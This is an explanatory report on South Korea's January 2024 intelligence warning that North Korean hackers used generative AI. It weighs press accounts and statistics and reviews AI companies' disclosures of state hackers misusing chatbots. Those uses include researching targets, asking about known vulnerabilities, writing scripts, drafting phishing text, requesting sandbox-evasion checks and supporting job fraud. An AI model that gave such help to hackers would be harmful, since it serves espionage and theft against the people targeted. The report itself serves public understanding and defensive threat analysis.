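# South Korea's January 2024 Warning That North Korean Hackers Were Using Generative AI

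## What the intelligence service said on 24 January 2024

On 24 January 2024, South Korea's National Intelligence Service (NIS) told reporters it had confirmed that North Korean hackers "use generative AI to search for hacking targets" and for "technologies needed for hacking". It added that it had not seen them use AI in an actual attack and that it would keep watching. *N. Korea attempts to use generative AI for hacking attacks*, a Yonhap story published by The Korea Times, attributes the quotations to a senior NIS official. The NIS said little else on the subject in the briefing, which was mostly about other things.

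Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or sound on request. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which had been public for little more than a year at the time, run on large language models (LLMs), a kind of generative AI trained on text to write and answer questions. Hackers can use a chatbot much as students or office workers do, to find out which institutions work on a subject or to get help with a difficult technical document. None of the press accounts of the briefing names the product the hackers used.

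Looking for targets is part of reconnaissance, the stage before an attack in which hackers choose and study the people or organisations they mean to break into. The claim and its limit are therefore consistent, since the NIS had seen AI used in preparation but not in the attacks themselves. The distinction is not always clear, though, because a break-in that began with an AI-assisted search for victims would depend partly on AI even if people did every later step by hand. No account records how the NIS would class such a case.

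### The service and the hackers

The NIS is South Korea's main intelligence agency, and it also defends the public sector against cyberattacks. It takes preventive measures for bodies including state agencies, public institutions, schools and government-funded research institutes, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide. The agency can therefore learn about North Korean hackers by spying on them or by studying intrusions into the networks it guards. It is unclear from the press accounts which of these led to the AI claim.

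Three of North Korea's state hacking groups, Lazarus, Andariel and Kimsuky, targeted South Korean defence technology, according to the Korean National Police Agency's press release *경찰청･방위사업청 등 관계기관 합동 특별점검을 통해 북한의 케이(K)-방산업체 해킹 공격 규명* (2024), which covers an investigation that ended three months after the briefing. They broke into some contractors directly and reached others through subcontractors with weaker security. Police attributed the attacks to the groups based on the internet addresses used, the way the attackers had set up their relay points, and their malicious software. Some victims didn't know about the break-in until the police contacted them.

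Kimsuky mainly spies on policy, defence and diplomatic circles. *AI and Cybersecurity in Digital Warfare on the Korean Peninsula* (Eom, 2024) cites the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency as saying that the group has gathered information worldwide since 2012, and describes its main targets as South Korean government agencies and specialists on Korea, the United States and Japan. Kimsuky has many names because security companies each choose their own. Microsoft calls it Emerald Sleet, formerly Thallium, and other sources call it Velvet Chollima, Black Banshee or APT43. Sources don't always treat these names as referring to the same group. SecurityWeek's *US, South Korea Detail North Korea’s Social Engineering Techniques*, for instance, mentions APT43 and Kimsuky as if they were two groups.

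The group relies heavily on spear-phishing, which uses deceptive messages written for a particular person or organisation to obtain information or plant malicious software. In June 2023 the NIS had joined American and other South Korean agencies in issuing an advisory on the method, the FBI's *North Korea Using Social Engineering to Enable Hacking of Think Tanks* (2023). The hackers posed as journalists and academics, among others, to get close to people who work on North Korea policy. Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency, in the NSA's *U.S., ROK Agencies Alert* (2023), said they "continue to impersonate trusted sources to collect sensitive information".

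Work of that kind requires knowing who the target is and whom the target would trust, and often writing well in a foreign language. A chatbot could help with this. In January, though, the NIS spoke only of "North Korean hackers", and no account of the briefing ties the AI claim to Kimsuky. Microsoft made that connection three weeks later.

### The briefing in Seongnam

The service held the briefing at the National Cybersecurity Cooperation Center in Seongnam, a city just south of Seoul, according to Asia Economy's *North Korea Enhances Hacking Capabilities*, which has the fullest account. The NIS had opened the centre in November 2022 so that government agencies and companies could respond to attacks together, as Jang reported in *NIS Opens Cybersecurity Cooperation Center for 'Public-Private Joint Response'*. (A photo caption in The Korea Herald's *Seoul’s spy agency accuses China of major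 cyber attacks* (2024) puts the event in Seoul itself.)

Baek Jong-wook, the third deputy director, spoke on the record about relations with North Korea. The North had been dropping references to a shared nation and to unification, and threatening to shrink or abolish its organisations for dealing with the South. Baek told reporters that people say a barking dog does not bite, but that in cyberspace attacks had always followed when relations soured.

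The AI remark came from someone else. Yonhap attributes it to the senior official, who spoke on condition of anonymity, while Asia Economy attributes it to the service as a whole. *South's spy agency warns of hacking havoc during April election* (Lee, 2024), a Korea JoongAng Daily report, also describes an unnamed official and a closed-door briefing. Anonymity is ordinary for an intelligence service, but it means that no account names the person who made the remark reported abroad.

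Much of the briefing was about South Korea's parliamentary election, due on 10 April. The NIS expected more fake news and deepfakes (AI-made imitations of real people) on social media, and more attempts to hack election systems. Asia Economy's *NIS*, an article from July 2023, reports that the service had already predicted more hostile cyber operations before the same vote. In October 2023 the NIS announced that a 12-week inspection had found security flaws in the National Election Commission's servers. The main opposition party accused it of meddling, as the Korea Herald reported in *'NIS meddling in politics with claims of election hacking'* (2023). South Korean readers therefore had some reason to be wary of an election-season warning from the NIS, although that dispute was about election servers, not AI.

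### Kim Jong-un's priorities, and China

Most of what the NIS said about North Korea concerned what its hackers had stolen and why. The service said they followed the stated priorities of the country's leader, Kim Jong-un. Early in 2023, Kim demanded a solution to food shortages, and hackers targeted South Korean agricultural and fisheries institutions. In August and September, he stressed naval power, and they turned to shipbuilders. After an October order to build more drones, they attacked drone companies and stole blueprints and other material. Eom reports that the targets included three agricultural institutions and four shipbuilding companies.

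The pattern makes the AI claim more plausible. The Korea Herald reported the service's view that North Korean hackers often changed targets quickly on Kim's orders. A team that spent the spring targeting crop research and has to break into shipyards by August needs to learn quickly which firms matter in an unfamiliar industry, what they make, and who works there. A chatbot is good at answering such questions. This is an inference, and no account of the briefing attributes it to the NIS.

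The intelligence service said North Korea had attacked defence companies in at least 25 countries over four years, including its partner Russia. Aviation made up 25 per cent of the targets, tanks 17 per cent, satellites 16 per cent and naval vessels 11 per cent. The service also suspected North Korean IT workers of taking jobs at foreign companies and planting malicious code in the software they wrote, to steal cryptocurrency. It warned that hackers might try to paralyse banking, energy or public services.

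The briefing also covered China, which the Korea Herald led with. The NIS said attacks from China were far fewer than North Korean ones but tended to do more damage. Chinese hackers worked slowly and quietly. In one case they took customer data and trade secrets from a South Korean company for several years, using malware disguised as open software. The NIS also described about 200 websites, set up by Chinese promotion companies, that posed as South Korean news outlets and carried pro-China and anti-American stories. It declined to say whether the Chinese state was behind the hacking, citing foreign relations.

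### How the press reported the AI claim

Reporters gave noticeably different versions of the AI remark. Smith and Yim (2024) included it in a Reuters story about a new study of North Korean AI research, *North Korea's AI development raises concerns, report says*. The trade press took the quotation from Yonhap. *North Korean Hackers Using AI in Advanced Cyberattacks* (Chakravarti, 2024) appeared the same day, and Cyber Daily's *North Korean hackers making increased use of AI tools* (2024) followed on 29 January.

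| Account | What the hackers were doing with AI | Use in actual attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Korea Times (Yonhap) | Searching for targets and for "technologies needed for hacking" | None |
| Smith and Yim (Reuters) | Searching for targets and needed technologies | Apparently none yet |
| Asia Economy | Identifying targets and searching for techniques | Apparently none yet, but possible at any time |
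| The Korea Herald | Integrating AI into hacking tools and techniques | No known case |
| Lee (Korea JoongAng Daily) | Apparently starting to use AI-made images and text to sow discord | Not mentioned |
| Chakravarti | Identifying targets and conducting "sophisticated cyberattacks" | Reported as happening |
| Cyber Daily | Scouting for targets, searching for technologies, and phishing | None seen, despite the phishing |

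Yonhap, Reuters and Asia Economy agree on the substance, and their version is the one to rely on. "Techniques" makes better sense than "technologies", and the difference is probably an accident of translation, since the Korean word *gisul* covers both and Asia Economy's English text was produced partly by translation software.

It is unclear how sure the service was. Yonhap quotes an official as saying the use "has been confirmed", but its story opens with "signs" that North Korea had tried it, and Reuters also reports signs. In mid-2024, NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* quoted an NIS official as saying "we have identified circumstances" in which hackers used generative AI to find targets. "Circumstances" sounds like a literal translation of *jeonghwang*, a word Korean officials often use for indications that fall short of proof. If the official in January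 used the same wording, the service had confirmed only that there were indications of use, not the use itself.

Accounts of the denial also vary. Yonhap reported that the official flatly said North Korea had not used generative AI in cyberwarfare. The other accounts that report the denial directly from the NIS say either that this had apparently not happened yet or that the service knew of no case. The hedged versions are more believable because an intelligence service can report what it has detected but can rarely rule out activity it has not.

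The Korea Herald's version goes further than the quotation. Integrating AI into hacking tools suggests that hackers were building it into their software, or at least their routine, but a person can look something up with a chatbot without changing any tools. The article doesn't directly quote anyone using the stronger wording, which seems to be a loose paraphrase.

Lee's version is about propaganda and omits the search for targets. The official may have made a separate remark that other reporters left out. But Asia Economy presents AI-made disinformation as something the NIS expected, and Lee's article is imprecise elsewhere. It gives the number of hacking attempts as a total for the year, while Yonhap and Asia Economy report the same number as a daily average. Lee's article alone is weak evidence that North Korea had already begun using AI for propaganda.

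Chakravarti's headline and opening sentence state that North Korean hackers were carrying out advanced attacks with AI. The official had denied this, but the article never mentions the denial. It quotes Anne Neuberger, then a US deputy national security adviser, who said that some North Korean and other hackers had tried to use AI to write malicious software faster and to find systems to exploit. Her statement is broader than the South Korean one.

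Cyber Daily repeats the denial but then writes that the NIS had seen North Korean hackers use AI in phishing, which is a form of attack. The confusion probably comes from a separate NIS outlook for 2024, since both articles quote the same passage from it. Chakravarti writes that the outlook highlights AI-assisted phishing by *cybercriminals*, without mentioning North Korea in that connection.

"Refining attack techniques" would be a poor summary of the claim for similar reasons. Refining a technique means improving it, for example by making it harder to detect or more likely to succeed. The quoted words don't describe any such improvement, since someone who searches for a technique learns what other people have already worked out.

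Six months later, Eom wrote that North Korea had "employed AI technologies for sophisticated assaults" and connected ChatGPT with the surge in hacking attempts during 2023. The NIS had not made that connection in January. In the mid-2024 remarks that NK Insider reported, the NIS official still claimed only that hackers used generative AI to search for and identify targets. The official's new claim was that there was a sign North Korea was trying to develop its own generative AI.

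## What evidence the service offered

The NIS published nothing that would let an outsider check the AI claim. Press accounts of the briefing leave out the names of the hacking group and the AI product, the number of cases, and any sample of what the hackers typed or got back. The only indication of time is the word "recently", which could refer to the hackers' activity or to when the service confirmed it. The quotation could describe one operator trying out a chatbot for an afternoon or several teams using one every day for months.

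An intelligence agency's statement can be good evidence even without published proof. Its strength depends on what the agency can see, what it gains by speaking, and whether independent sources agree.

### How the service could have known

Intercepted internet traffic is a possible source, though probably not on its own. Chatbot services encrypt their connections, so someone intercepting the traffic can normally see that a computer contacted the service but not what the user asked. The NIS described what the hackers were searching for, so it would have had to get past the encryption to learn this from traffic alone.

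The hackers' own equipment would have given the NIS more information. North Korean groups attack through relay servers, and if the agency seized or quietly monitored one, it could have found browsing histories, notes or saved chatbot answers. Such evidence is detailed but might reflect only one operator's habits.

The information may also have come from an ally or a company. In early January 2024 the NIS told The Korea Times (2024) in writing that it had "teamed up with our allies abroad" against North Korean cyber activity and strengthened its partnership with private security firms. South Korea had discussed that activity with the United States and Japan a month earlier, as *AI and Cybersecurity in Digital Warfare on the Korean Peninsula* notes. An AI company can see what its users type, and Microsoft, which published its findings on Kimsuky three weeks after the briefing, already belonged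 to a South Korean threat-intelligence network. That network worked with the science ministry and the Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA), which handles attacks on the private sector, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Increase in Generative AI Security Threats Next Year* (2023). (The Asia Business Daily is Asia Economy's English name.)

The channels existed, but there is no account of the AI claim coming through any of them. If Microsoft or the US government supplied the information, the January warning and Microsoft's February findings may rest on the same records, and their agreement would add little evidence.

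### The attack statistics

Most of the numbers reported alongside the AI claim concern hacking in general. The NIS said it had detected and responded to an average of 1.62 million hacking attempts a day against the public sector in 2023, 36 per cent more than in 2022. It attributed 80 per cent of them to North Korea (roughly 1.3 million a day) and 5 per cent to China (about 81,000). It also gave shares that took severity into account.

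| Origin | Share of attempts | Share by severity |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea | 80% | 68% |
| China | 5% | 21% |
| Everyone else (the remainder) | 15% | 11% |

The service rated severity by the scale of the damage, the importance of the case and the method of attack, according to The Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Enhances Hacking Capabilities... NIS Warns of Intensified Attacks*. Dividing each country's share in the second column by its share in the first gives 4.2 for China and 0.85 for North Korea, so the average Chinese attempt was rated about five times as severe as the average North Korean one. But the accounts differ on what the second column measures. The Korea Herald describes the figures as shares of "cyber security incidents of high significance", which would make a Chinese attempt about five times as likely as a North Korean one to become a serious incident. Lee's *South's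 spy agency warns of hacking havoc during April election* treats the 21 per cent as a share of the damage.

The figure of 1.62 million attempts is a daily average, which adds up to some 591 million over the year. Lee misread it as a yearly total, which would mean only about 4,400 attempts a day. In July 2023 the NIS had reported 1.18 million attempts a day for 2022 and 1.37 million a day for the first half of 2023, according to Daum's *More North Korean cyberattacks likely in lead up to general election*. The rise from 1.18 to 1.62 million is 37 per cent, which matches the announced 36 apart from rounding. The Korea Times probably made the same mistake three weeks before the briefing, when it gave 1.56 million as the total from January to 1 November. As a daily average, that number falls between the half-year and full-year figures, as expected.

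North Korea's share also rose considerably during 2023. The NIS had put it at about 70 per cent for the first half, so it must have been around 87 per cent in the second half for the full-year figure to reach 80. North Korea may have attacked much more, or the service may have changed how it attributes attempts. The accounts of the briefing don't discuss the change.

They don't define an "attempt" either, and totals depend heavily on the definition. The Asia Business Daily's *Increasing North Korean Hacks "2300 Attempts Made This Year* reports that South Korea's unification ministry and two affiliated organisations counted 2,313 attempts in the first eight months of 2024, or nine to ten a day. The national figure of 1.62 million a day is about 170,000 times as large. The foreign ministry and its affiliates faced nearly 100,000 attempts in the first half of 2026, according to The Korea Times'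 *Nearly 100,000 cyberattacks hit foreign ministry, affiliates in 6 months* (2026), but that is still only about 550 a day. The national figure therefore probably includes huge numbers of automated probes, in which a program tries one address after another looking for a way in.

None of these figures measures the use of AI. Security systems record what reaches a network, but they cannot record whether the sender used a chatbot to choose it. The number of attempts was already 15 per cent above the 2022 average in the first half of 2023, and the NIS did not link that rise to AI. The timing of ChatGPT's release in late 2022 fits Eom's suggestion that it contributed to the surge, but any other change in 2023 would fit equally well.

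### Trust and caution

The strongest reason to believe the NIS is that few organisations can observe North Korea's hackers as closely. The official also volunteered that the hackers had not yet used AI in an attack, which someone who wanted only to alarm the public would have had little reason to add.

But that limit is the part of the statement the NIS was least able to know. The service told The Korea Times that it had "detected and traced almost all cyberattack attempts". In the same article, Shin So-hyun, a research fellow at the Asan Institute in Seoul, said that no organisation can trace or prevent every attack on it, because attackers work covertly. Kwon Ho-cheon, who runs the research firm Global ICT Lab, said that many victims never find out. Shin and Kwon were speaking three weeks before the briefing and about hacking in general, but their objection is stronger for AI. An investigator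 holding a phishing email usually cannot tell whether a chatbot helped to write it, so the NIS could have missed AI's part even in some of the attacks it caught.

The NIS routinely warns about hackers before elections. Its cybersecurity centre did so in December 2021, ahead of the presidential vote the following March, according to Daum's *Cyberattacks targeting S. Korea's security strategies will increase during elections*. This makes it less likely that the service devised the AI remark for the 2024 campaign, though the timing, eleven weeks before the election, invites suspicion, and a routine warning can still serve an agency's interests. In July 2023 the service said it would only explain the threat to parties and candidates, and not help protect their systems, to avoid appearing to interfere, according to Asia Economy. The Korea Herald reports that the election commission agreed to the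 disputed inspection of its servers after the NIS informed it of at least seven North Korean attacks in two years.

The NIS also has a stake in cyber policy. South Korea released a revised national cybersecurity strategy in February 2024, and on 5 March the government issued a decree on the agency's cybersecurity work. The decree covers planning and coordination, information that others hand over voluntarily, and response measures (National Intelligence Service, 2024). The agency's role has kept growing since. *국정원 추진 9대 사이버보안 정책...AI방어팀 세계 첫 구축* (방, 2026) reports that it set up a national AI security centre in February 2025. In October 2026, after AI-assisted break-ins at financial firms and the state power company, former NIS director Park Jie-won urged the country to make more use of the service. Park pointed to a new law, then about three months from taking effect, that would let it act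 pre-emptively when it suspects a foreign state or an international group (배, 2026, *박지원 “국정원에 AI해킹 대비 ‘○○○ 프로젝트’, 적극 활용해야*).

An agency that gains duties as a threat grows has a motive to describe the threat as growing. That is a reason to want corroboration, but it doesn't show that the claim was false. The service's record on North Korean hacking is of limited help in judging the claim, because much of it consists of counts that nobody else can reproduce. Those counts are consistent from one announcement to the next, and South Korean police confirmed the break-ins at defence contractors, but neither fact bears directly on AI.

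### What others were saying at the time

The US official Anne Neuberger made a similar claim before the NIS did, saying on 18 October 2023 that North Korean hackers had tried to use AI. Digital Watch's *US official* calls her remark the first confirmation by a US government official that hackers were using AI in cyberwarfare. It has the same weaknesses as the South Korean statement, since The Korea Times' *N. Korea tries to use artificial intelligence to write malicious software* (2023) reports no cases, product or group. The article also quotes her as saying that Washington had formed a three-way arrangement with Tokyo and Seoul to deal with North Korean hacking, so the US and South Korea may have been drawing on shared intelligence. Their agreement is therefore weaker support than two independent discoveries would be.

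On 17 December 2023, South Korea's science ministry, KISA and the network that included Microsoft predicted that crime exploiting generative AI would increase in 2024 and that state-sponsored hackers might try to disrupt the April election, The Asia Business Daily reported. The forecast was about criminals and states in general, but it shows that South Korean officials already expected hackers to take up AI, which would make them readier to believe early signs of it. The NIS went further than the forecast by claiming that North Korean hackers had already started using AI.

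On the day of the briefing in Seongnam, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published its own assessment, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. It describes no specific cases either, and it doesn't name North Korea. It does list the kinds of source it used (classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources), and it shows how certain its judgments are with set terms that each stand for a range of probability. The NIS official used the word "confirmed" without such a scale.

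Britain's NCSC judged that every type of attacker, state or criminal, skilled or unskilled, was "already using AI, to varying degrees". For capable states with some limits on their resources, a description that fits North Korea well, it expected AI to help moderately with reconnaissance over the next two years, rather more with phishing, and very little with making malicious software. The South Korean claim about target searches therefore looks unremarkable. The NIS's denial is harder to reconcile with the British assessment, because the NCSC wrote that attackers were already using AI for phishing. North Korea may have lagged behind others, or the NIS may have had a narrower idea of what counts as an attack.

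Alongside the NIS claim, Reuters covered *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), a study by Hyuk Kim of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California, which 38 North had published the day before. The study draws on scientific journals and state media and lists its sources, so anyone can look them up. North Korea founded an AI research institute in 2013, and its scientists have used machine learning to arrange the fuel in a nuclear reactor safely and efficiently. They have also worked on a war game in which a program learns by trial and error, earning rewards for winning the battle, landing a high proportion of its artillery shells on the enemy, and surviving longer.

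None of this concerns hackers or chatbots, and the study doesn't corroborate the NIS. Training a war-gaming program takes specialists, whereas anyone with an account can ask a chatbot about a shipyard. But Kim also warns that North Koreans could get around sanctions and export controls, which mainly stop physical goods, by using foreign computing services over the internet. That warning applies to commercial chatbots, since they are such services.

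### What the service has said since

The NIS made its mid-2024 remark about North Korean "efforts to develop their own generative AI" to the South Korean publication Digital Daily, and NK Insider reported it that July. The service again offered no proof, but this time there was some related public material. A Pyongyang computing journal had published an in-depth paper on generative AI in its January 2024 issue. A programmer in Seoul who had graduated from a leading North Korean technical university before defecting said the North had the talent but would have difficulty with international exchange, internet access and powerful hardware. 38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), published that August, says it is uncertain to what extent the country was acquiring AI technology and training people abroad.

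"Efforts to develop" could mean anything from a student project to a working rival to ChatGPT. Hackers can also avoid foreign companies' oversight by downloading someone else's model instead of building their own. In August 2026 the South Korean security firm Genians reported that Kimsuky had set up tools for doing this, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korean Hacking Group Builds AI Tools for Cyberattacks, Report Says* (2026). On 29 October 2026 the NIS told members of parliament in a closed session that North Korea had created a body to direct the development of AI for defence, according to Yoo Young-ha, a lawmaker who spoke to reporters afterwards (송, *국정원 "北, 국방 AI 기술 육성 총괄조직 신설*, 2026).

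The service has said less about its statement that the hackers had not yet used AI in attacks. Its outlook for 2026 names "AI that hacks" as one of five main threats for the year, according to DigitalToday (2026). The science ministry and KISA likewise wrote that AI-based attacks would begin in earnest in 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Cyber Incident Reports Up 26% Last Year* (2026). The service's outlook also covers 2025, when North Korean hackers stole a record 2.2 trillion won. It lists their new tactics as the intensive use of flaws in IT products, phishing with QR codes, and abuse of the function that resets a lost phone. AI is not on that list, in which the service neither repeated nor withdrew what the official had said in Seongnam two years earlier.

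## What AI companies saw in their account records

On 14 February 2024, three weeks after the briefing in Seongnam, Microsoft and its partner OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported that Kimsuky had used LLMs to support its hacking. The companies could draw on account records, which contain a user's prompts (typed questions and instructions), the answers, and data about the connection. They described the hackers' requests in more detail than the NIS had, but didn't publish the prompts.

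### The reports of 14 February 2024

The investigation began with the hackers' computer systems rather than with suspicious questions put to the AI. Microsoft tracks more than 300 hacking groups, 160 of them tied to states, along with the online identities and computer systems they use. It collected activity from systems it had already linked to known groups and shared this with OpenAI, which looked for misuse of its own platform. OpenAI then closed accounts associated with five state-affiliated groups, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024): two Chinese groups, one Iranian, one Russian, and Kimsuky.

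The questions alone would have proved little, because a graduate student might ask a chatbot the same things as Kimsuky, such as which think tanks study North Korea's nuclear programme. A connection to systems the group has used before reveals the hacker. Outsiders can't check that connection because neither company published it, and a search that starts from known systems will tend to miss groups nobody has identified yet.

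Microsoft sorted Kimsuky's requests into four categories. The first was reconnaissance. The group asked about think tanks, government organisations and experts concerned with defence or North Korea's nuclear weapons. OpenAI describes these searches a little more broadly, as covering defence specialists in the Asia-Pacific region. The group also asked about publicly known software vulnerabilities, such as "Follina", a 2022 flaw in a Microsoft support tool. It got help with basic scripting (writing short programs) and web technologies. Finally, it had the models draft text that Microsoft thought was probably meant for spear-phishing messages to experts on the region.

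These requests fit the impersonation that Kimsuky already relied on. Microsoft noted that during 2023 the group was emailing specialists to try to get them to reply with their views on foreign policy towards North Korea. The victim only has to answer the email, so a model can help the group without writing any malicious software.

Neither company had seen a particularly new kind of AI-enabled attack. Microsoft also wrote that the research had not identified "significant attacks employing the LLMs we monitor closely". This wording does not rule out minor attacks or attacks using models the companies weren't monitoring.

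### How the findings compare with the South Korean claim

| Microsoft's category | What Kimsuky wanted from the models | Counterpart in the NIS statement |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Relevant experts, think tanks and government bodies | Searching for hacking targets |
| Vulnerability research | Explanations of flaws already public | Searching for hacking techniques |
| Basic scripting | Short programs and technical troubleshooting | Partly the search for techniques |
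| Social engineering (deceiving people) | Text probably meant for spear-phishing | None |

The first two categories closely match the January claim. Scripting matches it less closely, because asking a model how to do something is a search for a technique, but having it write the program goes further.

Microsoft reported that Kimsuky had used a model to draft phishing text, but not that it had sent any. The phishing text is new, and it nearly contradicts the NIS official's statement that the hackers had not used AI in an actual attack. If the group did send any, AI had already played a part in an attack, and the NIS either didn't know or didn't count it.

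The NIS and Microsoft described the same kinds of task, but not necessarily the same cases. The NIS had talked mostly about hackers who targeted shipyards, drone makers and defence companies, while Microsoft described a group interested in policy experts. The NIS named no group or product, so it may have been describing other hackers or another chatbot.

NK News' *North Korean hackers take phishing efforts to next level with AI tools* (2024) immediately compared the company reports with the NIS's "similar claims." Neither the article nor the companies said whether the agency and the companies shared a source. Both accounts may therefore rest on the same records, so the February reports support the NIS's claim but don't show that the agency discovered the hackers' use of AI independently.

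Even so, the reports make the core of the claim much more believable. They give no dates for Kimsuky's requests, but an investigation published three weeks after the briefing probably covers activity from before the briefing.

### Microsoft's motives and the verdict on GPT-4

Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and also sells security products. Its post about the hackers mentioned one of these products, Copilot for Security, an AI assistant for defenders. Bajak (2024), in *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use*, quotes the computer security veteran Gary McGraw, who asked why companies didn't build more secure models "instead of selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create".

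Bajak's story includes no reply from Microsoft. In emailed comments to TechTarget for *Microsoft, OpenAI warn nation-state hackers are abusing LLMs*, the company called the technology simply a tool, like many that attackers had used before, and said their use of it to speed up and scale attacks was "on the horizon". That doesn't answer McGraw. Microsoft came closest to answering in its original post, where it said the partners had acted against the hackers' accounts and were working on the models' safeguards.

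Microsoft sells security products, so it benefits if the threat looks serious, but it has also invested in OpenAI, so it benefits if misuse of OpenAI's models looks minor. Its finding that Kimsuky used the models is fairly credible, since this was awkward to admit about a partner's product. Its reassurance that the hackers gained little from using them deserves more suspicion, because it suits Microsoft's interests as an investor.

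OpenAI likewise said the activity was consistent with earlier tests, done with outside experts, in which GPT-4 (its leading model at the time) had offered "only limited, incremental capabilities" for malicious hacking beyond what people could already do without AI. That judgement covered one model in early 2024, and models have become much better at hacking since. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation by a Chinese state-sponsored group. By September 2026, according to CyberScoop, the company was reporting that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once held over lone criminals.

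### Google's and OpenAI's findings in early 2025

Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) gives the most detailed list of North Korean requests. Google's analysts, with help from an LLM, reviewed prompts that state-backed hackers had typed into the company's chatbot, Gemini. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the company did the research during 2024, so most or all of it concerns the period after the NIS briefing.

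Google found nine North Korean groups using Gemini, compared with more than 20 Chinese groups, more than 10 Iranian and three Russian. The North Koreans looked up companies in 11 sectors and 13 countries, the South Korean and US militaries, and German defence organisations. They also asked about South Korean nuclear power plants, including their locations and security. Gemini gave them only public information that an ordinary web search would also have found, though it probably saved them some time.

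Some of the questions were about organisations that the same group had tried to attack in phishing and malware campaigns, which Google had already detected and disrupted. This is better evidence for the NIS's claim about target searches than anything in the 2024 reports, because it links the searches to actual targets. Google doesn't give the order of events, so the group may have used Gemini to choose an organisation or to learn more about one it was already attacking.

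One group asked several times for code to record from a webcam, which Google thought might be a sign of frustration with the answers. Another asked for help writing software that could detect when it was running in a researcher's test environment, and received short pieces of code for simple checks. Google concluded that hackers were becoming more productive with AI but had not developed new capabilities.

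Google reported much less about Kimsuky, which it calls APT43. It detected members of the group using several public chatbots, and image generators that can make realistic human portraits. It says the purpose of the chatbot use is unclear, but then interprets a reference to chatbots alongside a Korean phrase about solving the North Korean nuclear issue as a sign that the group was researching South Korean policy. That is plausible given Kimsuky's usual interests, but a single phrase is weak evidence.

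Press reports again went further than the evidence. Jung (2025) wrote in *North Korea shows signs of ramping up ChatGPT use* that North Korean hackers had used Gemini to gain illegal access to information about the South Korean military and to steal cryptocurrency. Google had reported that they researched those subjects, which anyone can legally do.

OpenAI's *Cyber threat actors* (February 2025) reports that the company banned a small cluster of ChatGPT accounts after a tip from an unnamed industry partner. Some of the accounts behaved in ways consistent with Kimsuky. Others might have belonged to a second North Korean group, APT38, which an unnamed "credible source" had linked to the activity. OpenAI called the accounts only "potentially associated" with North Korean hackers, a weaker attribution than the one it made with Microsoft a year earlier.

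The users mostly wanted help with coding and debugging, whereas the 2024 requests had been mostly preparatory. They worked on publicly available tools for guessing passwords to remote computers and controlling machines remotely, asked how to hide malicious code, and looked for ways to phish cryptocurrency investors. OpenAI's assessment of the results had barely changed. It said the answers either offered no new capability or were refusals.

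While debugging, one user pasted in web addresses that hosted program files security companies apparently didn't know about. OpenAI passed the addresses on, and several companies' products now detect the files. This is unusually good evidence for this subject because security companies could examine the files themselves instead of relying on OpenAI's description of a conversation, although the files don't establish who made them.

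### Disclosures since then

Many later cases involve North Korean IT workers who use false identities to get hired abroad. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes accounts used to write CVs, invent people to give references, and produce answers during job interviews. Once hired, the workers apparently also used ChatGPT to do the job and to make excuses for avoiding video calls. OpenAI couldn't determine the users' locations or nationalities, and it said the same about a similar set of accounts that June (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) also focuses on these workers. The NIS had warned about such schemes in January 2024, but they aren't evidence for its claim about target searches.

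Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) includes a job-fraud case and a North Korean malware campaign. Automated safeguards stopped the campaign's hackers from establishing themselves on Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, according to the company's statement in *Crims laud Claude, use Anthropic's AI to plant ransomware*. The campaign tries to trick software developers into downloading malicious code. A case like this shows that the hackers wanted to use the model but gives little evidence of what they could have done with it.

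OpenAI was more cautious about attribution in October 2025 than it had been before. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) covers a cluster of accounts whose users wrote mainly in Korean, developed malicious software and drafted phishing emails, often about cryptocurrency. Their activity overlapped with a campaign against foreign diplomatic missions in South Korea that the security firm Trellix had described. The users also worked hours that fit the time zones of Korea and China. OpenAI considered all this consistent with North Korean hackers but said it could not attribute the accounts independently. Language and working hours are weak evidence here, because South Koreans also write in Korean and share the North's time zone.

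Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reports that a North Korean group called UNC1069 used Gemini to find out where cryptocurrency wallets store their data and tried to get it to write code to steal the money. The group also had Gemini write excuses in Spanish for rescheduling meetings. Google again described the group's use of AI as an aid to productivity. But another North Korean group, UNC4899, researched ways to exploit software flaws, and Google thought it was probably building the means to attack web browsers and devices at the edge of a network.

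The closest match to the NIS claim came two years after the briefing. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that the North Korean group UNC2970, which poses as corporate recruiters, used Gemini to research major defence and cybersecurity companies and their technical jobs and salaries. Hackers need this information to make fake job offers. The targets are also the kind the NIS had described, unlike the think-tank experts Microsoft identified.

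By October 2026 North Korean hackers were expanding their use of AI, though some had taken it up much more than others, according to Microsoft's *Tracking AI adoption in North Korean threat actor tradecraft* (2026).

### What account records leave out

An AI company sees only the activity on its own service. If a hacker asks ChatGPT about a defence company and Gemini about its staff, neither OpenAI nor Google sees both sets of questions. A banned user can also switch to a competitor. OpenAI said in its February 2025 report that it had "visibility into only a small portion" of the suspected job fraud. Google found little Russian activity on Gemini and suggested that Russian hackers might be avoiding Western services to escape monitoring. North Korean groups could do the same, so a group that doesn't appear in the records may still be using AI, and the groups that do appear may be the less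 careful ones.

Companies also choose what to publish. Microsoft called its 2024 profiles "a sample", picked to illustrate techniques that the industry should track, and OpenAI promised to keep the public informed "when warranted". The published cases show that certain uses occurred but not how common they were. The growing number of reports does not necessarily mean that hackers were using AI more. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it had greatly expanded its ability to investigate over the previous year, and a company that looks harder will find more even if the hackers' behaviour stays the same.

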